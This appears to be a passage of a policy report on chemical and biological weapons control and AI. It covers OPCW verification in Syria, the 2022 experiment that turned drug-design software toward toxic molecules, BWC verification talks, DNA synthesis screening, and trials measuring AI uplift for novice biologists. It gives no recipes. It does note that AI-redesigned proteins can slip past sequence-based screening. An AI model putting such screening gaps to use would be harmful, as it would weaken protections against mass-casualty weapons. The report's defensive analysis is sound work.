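Inspectors have succeeded most clearly with weapons that governments admitted to having. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian and American. OPCW staff watched the states destroy all of it, and the United States finished last, in July 2023.

That was after the final deadline of 2012, since the treaty gave members ten years, with one possible extension of up to five. The delay caused far less alarm than a secret stockpile would have, because inspectors knew where the remaining weapons were and could see the work continuing. But the total covers only the weapons that governments declared.

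### What Syria left out

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. It declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026). By 2014 the OPCW had verified the destruction of the declared stockpile, but President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons, as Koblentz (2026) recounts in *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

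The inspectors doubted Syria's declaration from the beginning. They compared it with samples, documents and interviews, and from 2014 identified 26 matters that Syria had not properly explained. By March 2026 they had resolved only seven. The other nineteen involved large quantities of weapons and agents that Syria might never have declared, and more than 100 locations might have been part of the programme. For more than a decade, the OPCW could therefore tell that the declaration was not credible, but not what was missing from it.

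After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government let inspectors visit suspect sites and handed over tens of thousands of pages of records. In May 2026 an OPCW team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type that had hit Ghouta. The UN's Izumi Nakamitsu called the find "momentous", according to the United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*. Russia's delegate replied that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself and that others needed to examine the evidence. In July OPCW members restored the voting rights that Syria had lost in 2021, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy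 of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In August 2025, experts from the old programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors postponed their visit because the area was unsafe, and asked the Syrians not to move the cylinders. When the team arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them in December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, the inspectors found only parts that might have come from the cylinders. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, does not expect a completely accurate declaration ever to be possible. Money may also run short. Koblentz warns that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying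 chemical weapons.

### Proving an attack after the fact

The OPCW was better at proving that attacks had happened. Until 2018 its investigators could determine whether a chemical weapon had been used but could not name the culprit. Western governments then pushed through the creation of a team that could name the culprits in Syria. AFP's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020) describes the team's first report, which blamed the Syrian air force for attacks on the village of Lataminah in March 2017.

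The team's fifth report, published in January 2026, concluded that on 1 October 2016, between 19:00 and 19:40, a helicopter under the control of a named Syrian air force unit dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita, injuring 35 people. The new Syrian government helped by providing records and access to the site. The standard of proof was "reasonable grounds", which is lower than a criminal court would require, and the report came more than nine years after the attack. The team's mandate covers only Syria, so members would have to decide case by case whether to create something similar for other countries.

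At Lataminah the Syrian air force used both sarin and chlorine, which water companies buy as a disinfectant. Sarin is on Schedule 1, but chlorine is on none of the schedules. Adding it would do little good, because it has so many lawful users that their declarations would overwhelm the inspectors, and a government could still buy a few cylinders without attracting attention. Chlorine becomes a weapon when a soldier loads it into a helicopter to drop on people. The general purpose criterion covers that use, but inspectors can usually apply it only after an attack.

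### The toxicity experiment of 2022

Syria's government relied on chemicals that had been familiar for decades. In 2022 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to search for new medicines, raised the question of what AI might add. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, runs a conference series on new science that might affect weapons treaties. For one of these conferences, the company had to prepare a talk on how others could misuse its technology.

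The company's researchers turned this into an experiment, which Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) described in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Software that designs medicines normally avoids toxic molecules, but the team made its software seek them. The software produced about 40,000 candidates that it predicted to be highly toxic, in less than six hours according to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). Some resembled known chemical weapons, which suggests that the predictions were not just noise.

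The researchers ran the experiment entirely on a computer and made none of the molecules, so the toxicity scores remained a model's estimates. The experiment gave no evidence that a chemist could make a given candidate, in small or large amounts, or that the product would survive storage and delivery. The software proposed almost two molecules a second, but a laboratory that made and tested one a day would need about 110 years to get through them all, so proposing more molecules does not bring a weapon proportionally closer.

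Critics thought the reaction was overblown. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons unreasonable and remarked that the world already had enough of them. This is a strong point about motive, since someone who wants to poison people already has many known poisons to choose from, but it is a weaker reply to what worried the researchers. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the researchers' paper as a "wake-up call" for companies that had given little thought to misuse. An ordinary firm had designed toxic molecules with its own software in an afternoon, and nobody outside would have known if it had kept quiet.

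### The OPCW's advisers on AI

The OPCW's scientific advisers had followed AI for about a decade, but the organisation did much more work on it in 2024, with a meeting of experts and a conference in Morocco. A working group of fifteen specialists then studied the subject in 2025, meeting in The Hague and Shanghai. Its report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared in March with sixteen recommendations.

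The group explains that making highly toxic chemicals used to require ingredients, special equipment, suppliers and a great deal of tacit knowledge, the kind a chemist picks up by fixing things that go wrong. AI tools for planning chemical production now lower the knowledge barrier by suggesting steps and conditions that an expert would once have had to work out. Some vendors offer these tools to anyone, with little or no identity check. The group says much less about the other barriers falling, and it describes the spread of automated laboratories as a trend to watch.

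These laboratories could change the evidence that inspectors rely on. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and the provider's robots do the work. A study by the research organisation RAND identified fifteen providers. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment. Customers of either kind of laboratory might never buy chemicals or equipment, so authorities that watch for suspicious purchases would see only part of the activity. The provider, however, handles all the materials and can keep a complete record of the orders. The group therefore recommends working with companies on identity checks and screening, and drawing up a list of warning signs that national authorities could use. The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

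Members send declarations in several languages, some in formats that computers can't read. To help inspectors, the group recommends a system that translates the declarations, extracts the figures and flags inconsistencies, with an expert checking the results. It also recommends hiring data scientists and training inspectors in simulated plants. These modest improvements would help most with declared industry. A tool that compares declarations could not have found Syria's undeclared bombs, though it might have flagged some of the contradictions sooner.

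### How much is known about chemical uplift

The working group reviewed published research and heard from experts. It did not measure uplift, and its mandate ended before the models of 2026 appeared. Its conclusion that AI lowers barriers is plausible, but it does not indicate by how much.

Most published trials of uplift have used biological tasks, perhaps because infections, unlike poisons, can spread. Developers' assessments also focus more on biology. OpenAI puts biological and chemical weapons in one risk category. When it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it applied its stricter safeguards to the whole category as a precaution, but the danger it described was that the model might help a novice do severe biological harm. Grouping the two is reasonable for protection, since a filter can cover both, but it is less useful as evidence because a model could give real help with biology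 and very little with chemistry, or the reverse.

Biological and chemical weapons differ physically, so findings about one may not apply to the other. Microbes multiply, so a tiny amount can be enough, but a chemical attack on many people requires a large quantity of agent, which attackers must still obtain and handle even with AI advice. This is much less of an obstacle for small attacks, and the case for model safeguards against those does not depend on AI being able to produce a weapon of mass destruction.

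### Do new molecules make the lists obsolete?

The main criticism of the schedules is that they are updated too slowly. In March 2018 attackers used a nerve agent that was not on any schedule against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Members responded by adding four entries to Schedule 1, which took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. They were the first additions since diplomats wrote the treaty. Software that proposes 40,000 candidates in an afternoon will always outpace this process. The OPCW's advisers accept that thousands of chemicals related to known agents may be similarly lethal and fall outside current controls.

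Defenders of the treaty are right that the general purpose criterion already bans every one of these molecules as a weapon, and Arias's reply on the frog toxin used the same reasoning. But a general ban can't replace the schedules. They determine what companies report and which plants inspectors examine most closely, and they give customs officers a list to check against. None of this covers a new molecule until somebody adds it to the schedules.

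The better defence concerns production, because a government that wants a new agent for its army still needs ingredients, a plant, trained staff, munitions and somewhere to test and store the result. The treaty bans shells and bombs specifically designed to release toxic chemicals, whichever chemical they carry. In Syria, inspectors found chemical residues, empty storage containers, rockets, documents and people willing to talk about the programme, and none of this evidence depended on the agent being on a list. A new molecule would also need years of testing that a known one does not.

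Those traces were useful only once inspectors could reach them, and a small group would leave fewer. But a small group also has the least reason to start with an untested design. Attackers in Syria had already avoided the schedules by using an existing industrial gas, so AI-designed molecules widen an existing gap. For most would-be attackers, help with planning and troubleshooting probably matters more than new designs, because it also applies to familiar chemicals.

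AI may also narrow part of the gap. Laboratories identify an unknown substance by comparing its measured signature with a library of known ones, but these libraries contain only a fraction of existing chemicals. The advisers propose using AI to predict the signatures of molecules nobody has made, so that inspectors could recognise a new agent the first time they encountered it. They also want the OPCW to search for dangerous chemicals outside the schedules before an attacker does. That search would repeat the 2022 experiment for defence, and the OPCW would have to guard the results as carefully as any list of weapons.

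## Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, more than twenty years before the chemical treaty. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) counts 189 parties and no independent body like the OPCW to check on them. Members meet in Geneva, file voluntary reports on how they carry out the treaty, and otherwise trust each other. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) calls it "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

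### What the treaty forbids

Under Article I, members may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The same applies to weapons and equipment designed to spread them. Like the chemical treaty's general purpose criterion, this covers even organisms that nobody has made yet. Article III, the non-proliferation clause, bars members from passing such weapons on or helping anyone make them. Article X is in tension with this because it obliges members to give each other the widest possible access to biology for peaceful purposes. Shearer, Vahey and colleagues note that each state decides for itself what Article X requires.

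Quantity is a much weaker test for germs than for chemicals, because microbes multiply. A population that doubles every hour grows almost 17-million-fold in a day, so the amount in a laboratory's freezer is a poor guide to how much the laboratory could have next week. Inspectors have no equivalent for germs of the 8 kg of plutonium whose diversion the IAEA aims to detect.

The negotiators knew they were leaving inspections out. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, largely because his advisers saw little military use for weapons so slow and unpredictable. Diplomats then separated biological weapons from the harder talks on chemical ones, which armies still wanted to keep. The Soviet Union would not admit inspectors, and it was unclear what they would inspect. Lewis (2026) recalls in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that planners at first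 even considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also be used in a weapons programme.

A treaty member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. Any of the Council's five permanent members, which once included the Soviet Union, can veto an investigation.

### Biopreparat

Leaving out inspectors was a reasonable bet if every member thought the weapons were useless, but the Soviet leadership did not think so. In the early 1970s, while joining the treaty, it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed medicines and vaccines. Some of them really did, which made the cover convincing. Tens of thousands of people in Biopreparat and separate military laboratories worked on the largest biological weapons programme in history.

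In April 1979 a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk leaked germs that killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but the treaty gave them no right to inspect the plant, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible for years.

Proof of the violation came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the violation went undetected because the treaty relied too heavily on members' self-reporting.

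Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years. Russia kept its military laboratories closed, while its teams toured American drug plants. Those tours alarmed the industry just as diplomats in Geneva were starting to discuss inspections for all treaty members.

### The talks that ended in 2001

Those discussions were meant to produce a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. A 1997 draft would have required each state to send a declaration to a future organisation within 60 days (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997). The number of days, the organisation and the whole provision were in square brackets, which mark text that negotiators have not agreed. By 2001 the draft combined declarations with visits to some of the declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it that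 July, and the talks stopped.

Wasil and colleagues note that protecting trade secrets was one reason the ban on biological weapons has no inspectors. Inspectors would have needed the samples and production records that companies guard most closely, and the United States had the most to lose because it had the largest biotechnology industry.

Biodefence raised a similar problem for governments. Researchers who test a vaccine or a detector often have to work with the germ it targets, so a defensive laboratory can look a lot like an offensive one. An enemy could also learn from a full declaration of such work which diseases a country had and had not prepared for.

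The dispute over export controls concerned trade rather than secrecy. Some exporting countries coordinate to refuse sales of equipment and organisms that could help a weapons programme. Importing countries, including Iran, regard these refusals as a breach of Article X. The United States feared that a protocol would give these countries a way to challenge its controls.

American officials also argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat. The same draft can be both too weak and too intrusive. This combination is Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, and Volpe places biotechnology there in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

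### An AI system to verify the ban

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was a surprise because American governments had resisted binding verification for more than two decades. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel.

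Very little followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by the disarmament specialist Jean Pascal Zanders, reports that the White House and the State Department published no plan. The American delegation brought no working paper to the treaty meetings that December and held a lunchtime event instead. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains, trace the source of an outbreak and screen orders for DNA. He mentioned verification only in closing and did not connect it to AI. When a campaigner asked how anyone would establish that such a system worked, the speakers avoided the question.

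Zanders judges that Trump had no concrete system in mind. Fluegel, writing before the December event, did not expect AI to close the verification gap either, but advised diplomats to treat the speech as a political opportunity. A president who wants to export American AI might pay for tools that help poorer countries with their reports and biomedical research, which would at least get Washington involved. The advice was sensible, though Fluegel already saw the opportunity starting to fade.

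AI could help monitor compliance. The Georgetown Security Studies Review says it could analyse compliance data faster and on a larger scale than human analysts can, and Fluegel mentions searching public information for hints of secret programmes. But many of its findings could be false alarms, and inspectors would need to check them. In a hypothetical case, software examines 10,000 laboratories, ten of which hide weapons work. It flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, so about 100 of the 109 flagged laboratories are innocent. The OPCW could visit that many in half a year. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so a government could use the list to accuse its rivals, and the guilty could point to the hundred mistakes to defend themselves.

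The hypothetical error rate is also optimistic. Software learns to recognise a secret weapons programme from examples, and few have been confirmed. A laboratory's publications and purchases may look the same whether its work is defensive or offensive.

### The working group in late 2026

Members were already discussing verification again when Trump gave his speech. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, a year after the United States proposed one, according to CBW Events. The group covers seven topics, including verification, scientific advances and help for poorer members. It decides by consensus, so any of the 189 members can block its report.

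The chair of the BWC Working Group, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, hoped to finish its work in December 2025 with the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The group ran out of time, and Russia blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that was supposed to act on the results. Members agreed to three more week-long sessions in 2026.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the observer Richard Guthrie, covers the session of August 2026. On the second day Meyer put the share of formally agreed text at 90.6 per cent, but members may withdraw their agreement to any passage if the whole report fails. The remaining text contained the old disputes. Guthrie thought the hardest was probably refusals to export, which members were still arguing about twenty-five years after the protocol talks. Iran and Russia had raised objections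 in recent sessions. In this one, the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the discussion of verification, less than a year after Trump had promised to enforce the treaty.

Even if adopted in full, the draft would not create inspectors. It proposes a further working group, open to all members, to develop measures for checking compliance. According to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch facilitator offered a compromise in August on what that group would discuss: prohibited activities, agents and toxins with their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. The list closely follows Article I, and the facilitator said it was deliberately not too prescriptive about what the experts should discuss.

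A body to review new science has better prospects. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes measurable progress on how often the body would report. It could at least give members a shared account of what AI can do in biology. But Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process risked "imploding" without agreement.

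The last session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged members to reach consensus that week so that the treaty's review conference could adopt the report in 2027. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) adds that Guterres listed what the treaty still lacks after half a century, including a way to verify compliance.

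### Lewis's case against a new agreement

In August 2026, news that American researchers had used AI to design new viruses led to calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons. The viruses attack only bacteria. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, considers these calls "disconnected from reality" and sets out what an agreement would need.

Governments must see the same danger. The Cuban missile crisis gave American and Soviet leaders a common fear, and a generation of treaties followed. Governments must also agree that the danger requires joint action, and Lewis sees little sign of this. Russia's thinking is unclear, while China worries about AI as a weapon but seems to believe it can manage the risk without pausing development. Few countries should take part, since each one added makes agreement harder. Lewis would therefore keep the talks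 out of the UN and would not let companies join as equals of states. China has to be included, but it might use negotiations to slow the United States down. Lewis recalls that in past talks on conventional arms, China proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own.

Lewis adds that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, since they may infect the attacker's own side. AI might improve their design but would not remove that problem. Mistakes about dual-use sites can also do harm. Lewis cites the American bombing of a drug factory in Sudan in 1998, after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to biological weapons. The American accusation actually concerned an ingredient for nerve gas, but the example still shows how little outsiders can learn about a factory from a distance.

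The working group's difficulties support Lewis's advice to keep the number of countries small. But the nuclear and chemical treaties each have more than 190 parties, and both have inspectors. Both began with an understanding between Washington and Moscow, which other countries then joined. Lewis's advice is better read as a rule about who should begin the talks than as a limit on how many countries can eventually sign.

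The argument that biological weapons are hard to use is weaker. Japan used them in China during the Second World War, and letters containing a biological agent killed five people in the United States in 2001, although Lewis writes that nobody has used them apart from attacks on a salad bar and a subway car. The risk of infecting one's own side deters only those who care about it. Yassif, Korol and Kane make this point in the collection by Bertherat and colleagues, citing Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried several times in the 1990s to carry out large biological attacks and failed. Controls within each country matter more than any treaty for stopping such groups.

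Lewis does not reject arms control altogether, but prefers to ask what else existing agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention need. The working group has been trying to do something similar.

### What verification could still achieve

Fluegel reports that some experts now think true verification of the biological ban is impossible, but true verification is a very high standard. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, monitoring has to make detection likely enough that cheating is not worthwhile, and partial measures can contribute to that. A false declaration gives investigators something to disprove. Occasional visits force a programme to hide more, which takes money and time.

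Iraq provides the best evidence that determined inspectors can succeed. After the 1991 war, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more material for growing microbes than its hospitals could have used. Iraq could not explain the difference, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had run an offensive programme. The Security Council had imposed the inspections on a defeated country, and no state would voluntarily grant inspectors such powers. But their method was ordinary accounting, which is generally considered useless for detecting biological weapons. It worked because the programme was large, and a smaller, more modern one might leave no such surplus.

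Yassif, Korol and Kane argue that denying materials and expertise can work against small groups, which usually lack money and trained staff. States have both, so the aim should be to make a weapons programme unattractive to them through more openness about research, better methods for tracing an attack to its source, and real penalties. Bertherat and three colleagues at the UN's disarmament research institute agree that openness would help, but do not expect it to be enough alone.

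Another approach is to make an attack less effective. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) combines prevention with early detection, tracing, response and recovery. In the NTI collection, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns against relying on good defences to discourage attackers, because defences are generally weak and a policy that depends on them could draw attention to that weakness.

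Verification would also be useful for clearing wrongly suspected countries, even if it seldom caught a guilty one. A study that Bertherat and colleagues' collection describes as the most comprehensive available found that governments or analysts had suspected 44 countries of seeking biological weapons since 1915. Of these, 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one, so about two in five suspicions were probably unfounded.

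### Perceived intent

Nathan Paxton of NTI thinks such suspicions could become the main danger. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published on the day of that meeting in September 2026, he argues that rivals may react more to what they think the other side intends than to what it can do. AI companies had just published cases of misuse that could support weapons development, and Anthropic had tried to judge users' intent from the science and the social context, such as the user's country and institution. Paxton doubts that a government's intent is any easier to judge, because it depends on strategy and politics far from the laboratory.

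The argument draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that leaders tend to assume the worst about a rival and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. American politicians and executives say both that AI may become powerful enough to end humanity and that the United States must stay ahead and keep China out. Chinese leaders who hear both statements might conclude that the United States is seeking a decisive weapon, and might reconsider American biodefence work in that light. If they expanded their own programme in response, Americans would see a threat, and each side's precautions would seem to confirm the other's fears, a pattern political scientists call a security dilemma.

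Paxton offers this as a risk and has no evidence that Chinese leaders have changed their view of American biological research. But the mechanism has a precedent. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's second-in-command, wrote that he had believed the United States was also breaking the treaty, until a tour of American sites in 1991 changed his mind. By then the Soviet programme had existed for almost two decades, and there were other motives for it, so an earlier tour might not have stopped it.

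If Paxton is right, an agreement could be worthwhile even if AI gives weapons makers little help. The argument also complicates Lewis's first requirement. The United States and China may both fear AI-assisted biological weapons, but they may fear each other rather than a common threat, which can make talks harder.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Making biological weapons has no bottleneck like enriched uranium. The closest thing to a supply control is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Researchers who need a particular piece of DNA usually order it from a company, which builds it from the sequence they send. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. If something looks wrong, staff can ask questions or refuse the order.

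Screening DNA orders avoids much of the difficulty that defeated the protocol, because a DNA company has to read a sequence anyway to make it. The company therefore learns almost nothing new from screening, though customers may object if their orders are stored for a long time.

Several large companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to set common screening standards. The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80 per cent of the world's capacity for making genes to order. This is the industry's own estimate, and it measures capacity rather than the share of orders that companies screen. The last few per cent of the market matter more than their size suggests, because honest laboratories choose a supplier on price and speed, while someone with bad intentions has a reason to look for one that does not check. Screening 80 per cent of the market would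 therefore not necessarily stop 80 per cent of attackers.

American rules cover only part of the market. The government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010. In April 2024, a new framework made screening a condition of federal research money, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Scientists with federal life-science grants were to buy only from companies that followed the framework. It also applied to makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory produce its own DNA. A private company with no federal money could still buy from any supplier.

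On 5 May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, and in September 2026 the government had still not posted a new version. The order left in doubt whether screening would become stricter on 13 October 2026, as the old version required. Under that version, companies had to look for close matches to organisms and toxins on official control lists until that date, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. From then on, they were also to look for other sequences known to make an organism harmful, whether or not they came from a listed organism. Meanwhile the administration has begun to revive biosecurity work it had cut, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*.

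Only Congress can close the gap for private buyers, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). An open letter of 3 June 2026, reprinted in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), asked legislators to make screening compulsory for both DNA companies and makers of synthesis machines. It also called for companies to keep records, so that investigators could trace an order that had seemed harmless when it arrived. The letter's supporters included heads of leading AI companies and critics of the industry.

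An American law would not bind foreign companies directly, but AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that it would still influence them, because those that refused to comply would lose access to the world's largest market. This should work on companies that want American customers, but it gives the United States no leverage over a small supplier that serves only its own region or a government that makes its own DNA.

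Screening could miss harmful proteins designed with AI. Many toxins are proteins, and DNA encodes the sequence of building blocks in each protein. A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and proteins with quite different sequences can have similar shapes, but screening programs mostly compare sequences. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) describes AI design software as able to create novel protein structures. Such software could in principle design a harmful protein whose sequence resembles nothing on the list. New molecules can likewise fall outside the chemical schedules.

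In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported a computer-only test in which screening programs missed some redesigned versions of known harmful proteins. The team worked with the programs' developers on an update, and the updated programs caught nearly all the designs that seemed most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so the test could not establish how many would have been harmful. It did show that developers can improve screening quickly once they know about a weakness. In the longer run, screeners will need to predict what a sequence does, probably with AI of their own, and records will matter more because some designs will get through.

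The design tools are also most useful to the people who depend least on commercial suppliers. At a meeting summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), some participants expected specialised design tools to extend what sophisticated actors can do, and general chatbots to spread basic knowledge to many more people. A state laboratory with the skill to test new proteins can probably make its own DNA. A novice is more likely to want something already known, which existing screening can recognise if the order goes to a company that screens.

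## How much AI helps with biological weapons: trials and detected misuse

The ban on biological weapons has no inspectors and relies heavily on the weapons being hard to make, so it matters how much easier AI makes the work. The evidence comes from written tests, uplift studies and AI companies, which can see what their customers ask for.

### Test questions

In early 2025 AI models began to beat specialists on written tests of laboratory biology. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. o3 scored about 44 per cent, while the experts, who could search the internet, averaged about 22 per cent.

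The model therefore beat nearly all the experts while getting more than half the questions wrong. An expert can often spot a bad answer before acting on it, but a novice may spend a week following it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write such questions in technical language, so the tests assume a user who can describe the problem properly. The tests also leave out manual skill and the experience that lets a biologist notice when something is going wrong. A high score shows that a model contains useful information, but not that a novice could extract it and use it successfully.

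### Plans and computer tasks

Planning trials are a little more realistic. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had twelve teams of three play non-state attackers and plan an attack over seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two AI models from 2023. Experts rated how workable each plan was and found no statistically significant difference between teams with and without AI. With so few teams, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

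In January 2024, OpenAI published a bigger trial of GPT-4, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

The next generation of models did better. In 2025 Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for obtaining a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. Partly because of this result, Anthropic released Opus 4 that May with stricter safeguards as a precaution. The trial was small, and it tested only whether participants could write a good plan, not whether they could carry it out.

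In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and on some sets of tasks they beat experts. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were evidently not using them as effectively as they could have. These tasks resemble real research more than an exam does, but none of them requires laboratory work.

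### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Before 2025, public trials in actual laboratories had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the company's summer 2025 trial as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial on AI and biology.

The team recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. They worked separately in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They were trained only in safety and, for four hours before the random assignment, in using AI models. They received goals without instructions and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

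The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

That null result is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because there were only nine successes. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Before the trial, the researchers had assumed that 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would succeed. They calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

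The other measures mostly favour AI. On the core task that participants found easiest, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80 and 63 per cent, and the difference was significant. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke four of the five laboratory tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

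Across all five tasks combined, AI makes a novice an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than a planned one. Still, a small benefit fits the data better than none, and a fivefold benefit hardly fits at all.

The participants' records help explain the gap between test scores and laboratory results. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show what healthy cells look like, while a chatbot mostly describes them. On one core task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. The AI group placed its first orders sooner but was no more likely to order the right things. People who used the models more did not do better on the easiest core task.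 As the weeks passed, the AI group found the models less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

The trial was easier than real weapons work in some ways. The materials were already in the building, the tasks were separate and sometimes simplified, and nobody had to set up a laboratory in secret. But the trial may also understate what AI can do, because a more practised user, or one with more than eight weeks, might get further. Real plotters could also work together, which the participants could not.

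Outside experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had expected success rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it, overestimating both the novices' ability and how much AI would help them. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together once they had seen the results and one another's forecasts. They also predicted that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. It makes sense that the risk would rise less than the success rate, because laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker lacks.

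### Why an old result does not clear a new model

The laboratory trial began with Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and several OpenAI models, including o3. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.6. When a trial takes a summer to run and half a year to write up, the leading companies will usually have replaced the models it tested before the results appear.

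The delay probably matters, because models appear to be improving quickly. In the planning trials, researchers found no clear benefit from 2023 models but a large one from Opus 4. The tests differed, so they can't show how fast models are improving, but they are a good reason not to assume that the 2025 laboratory result still holds.

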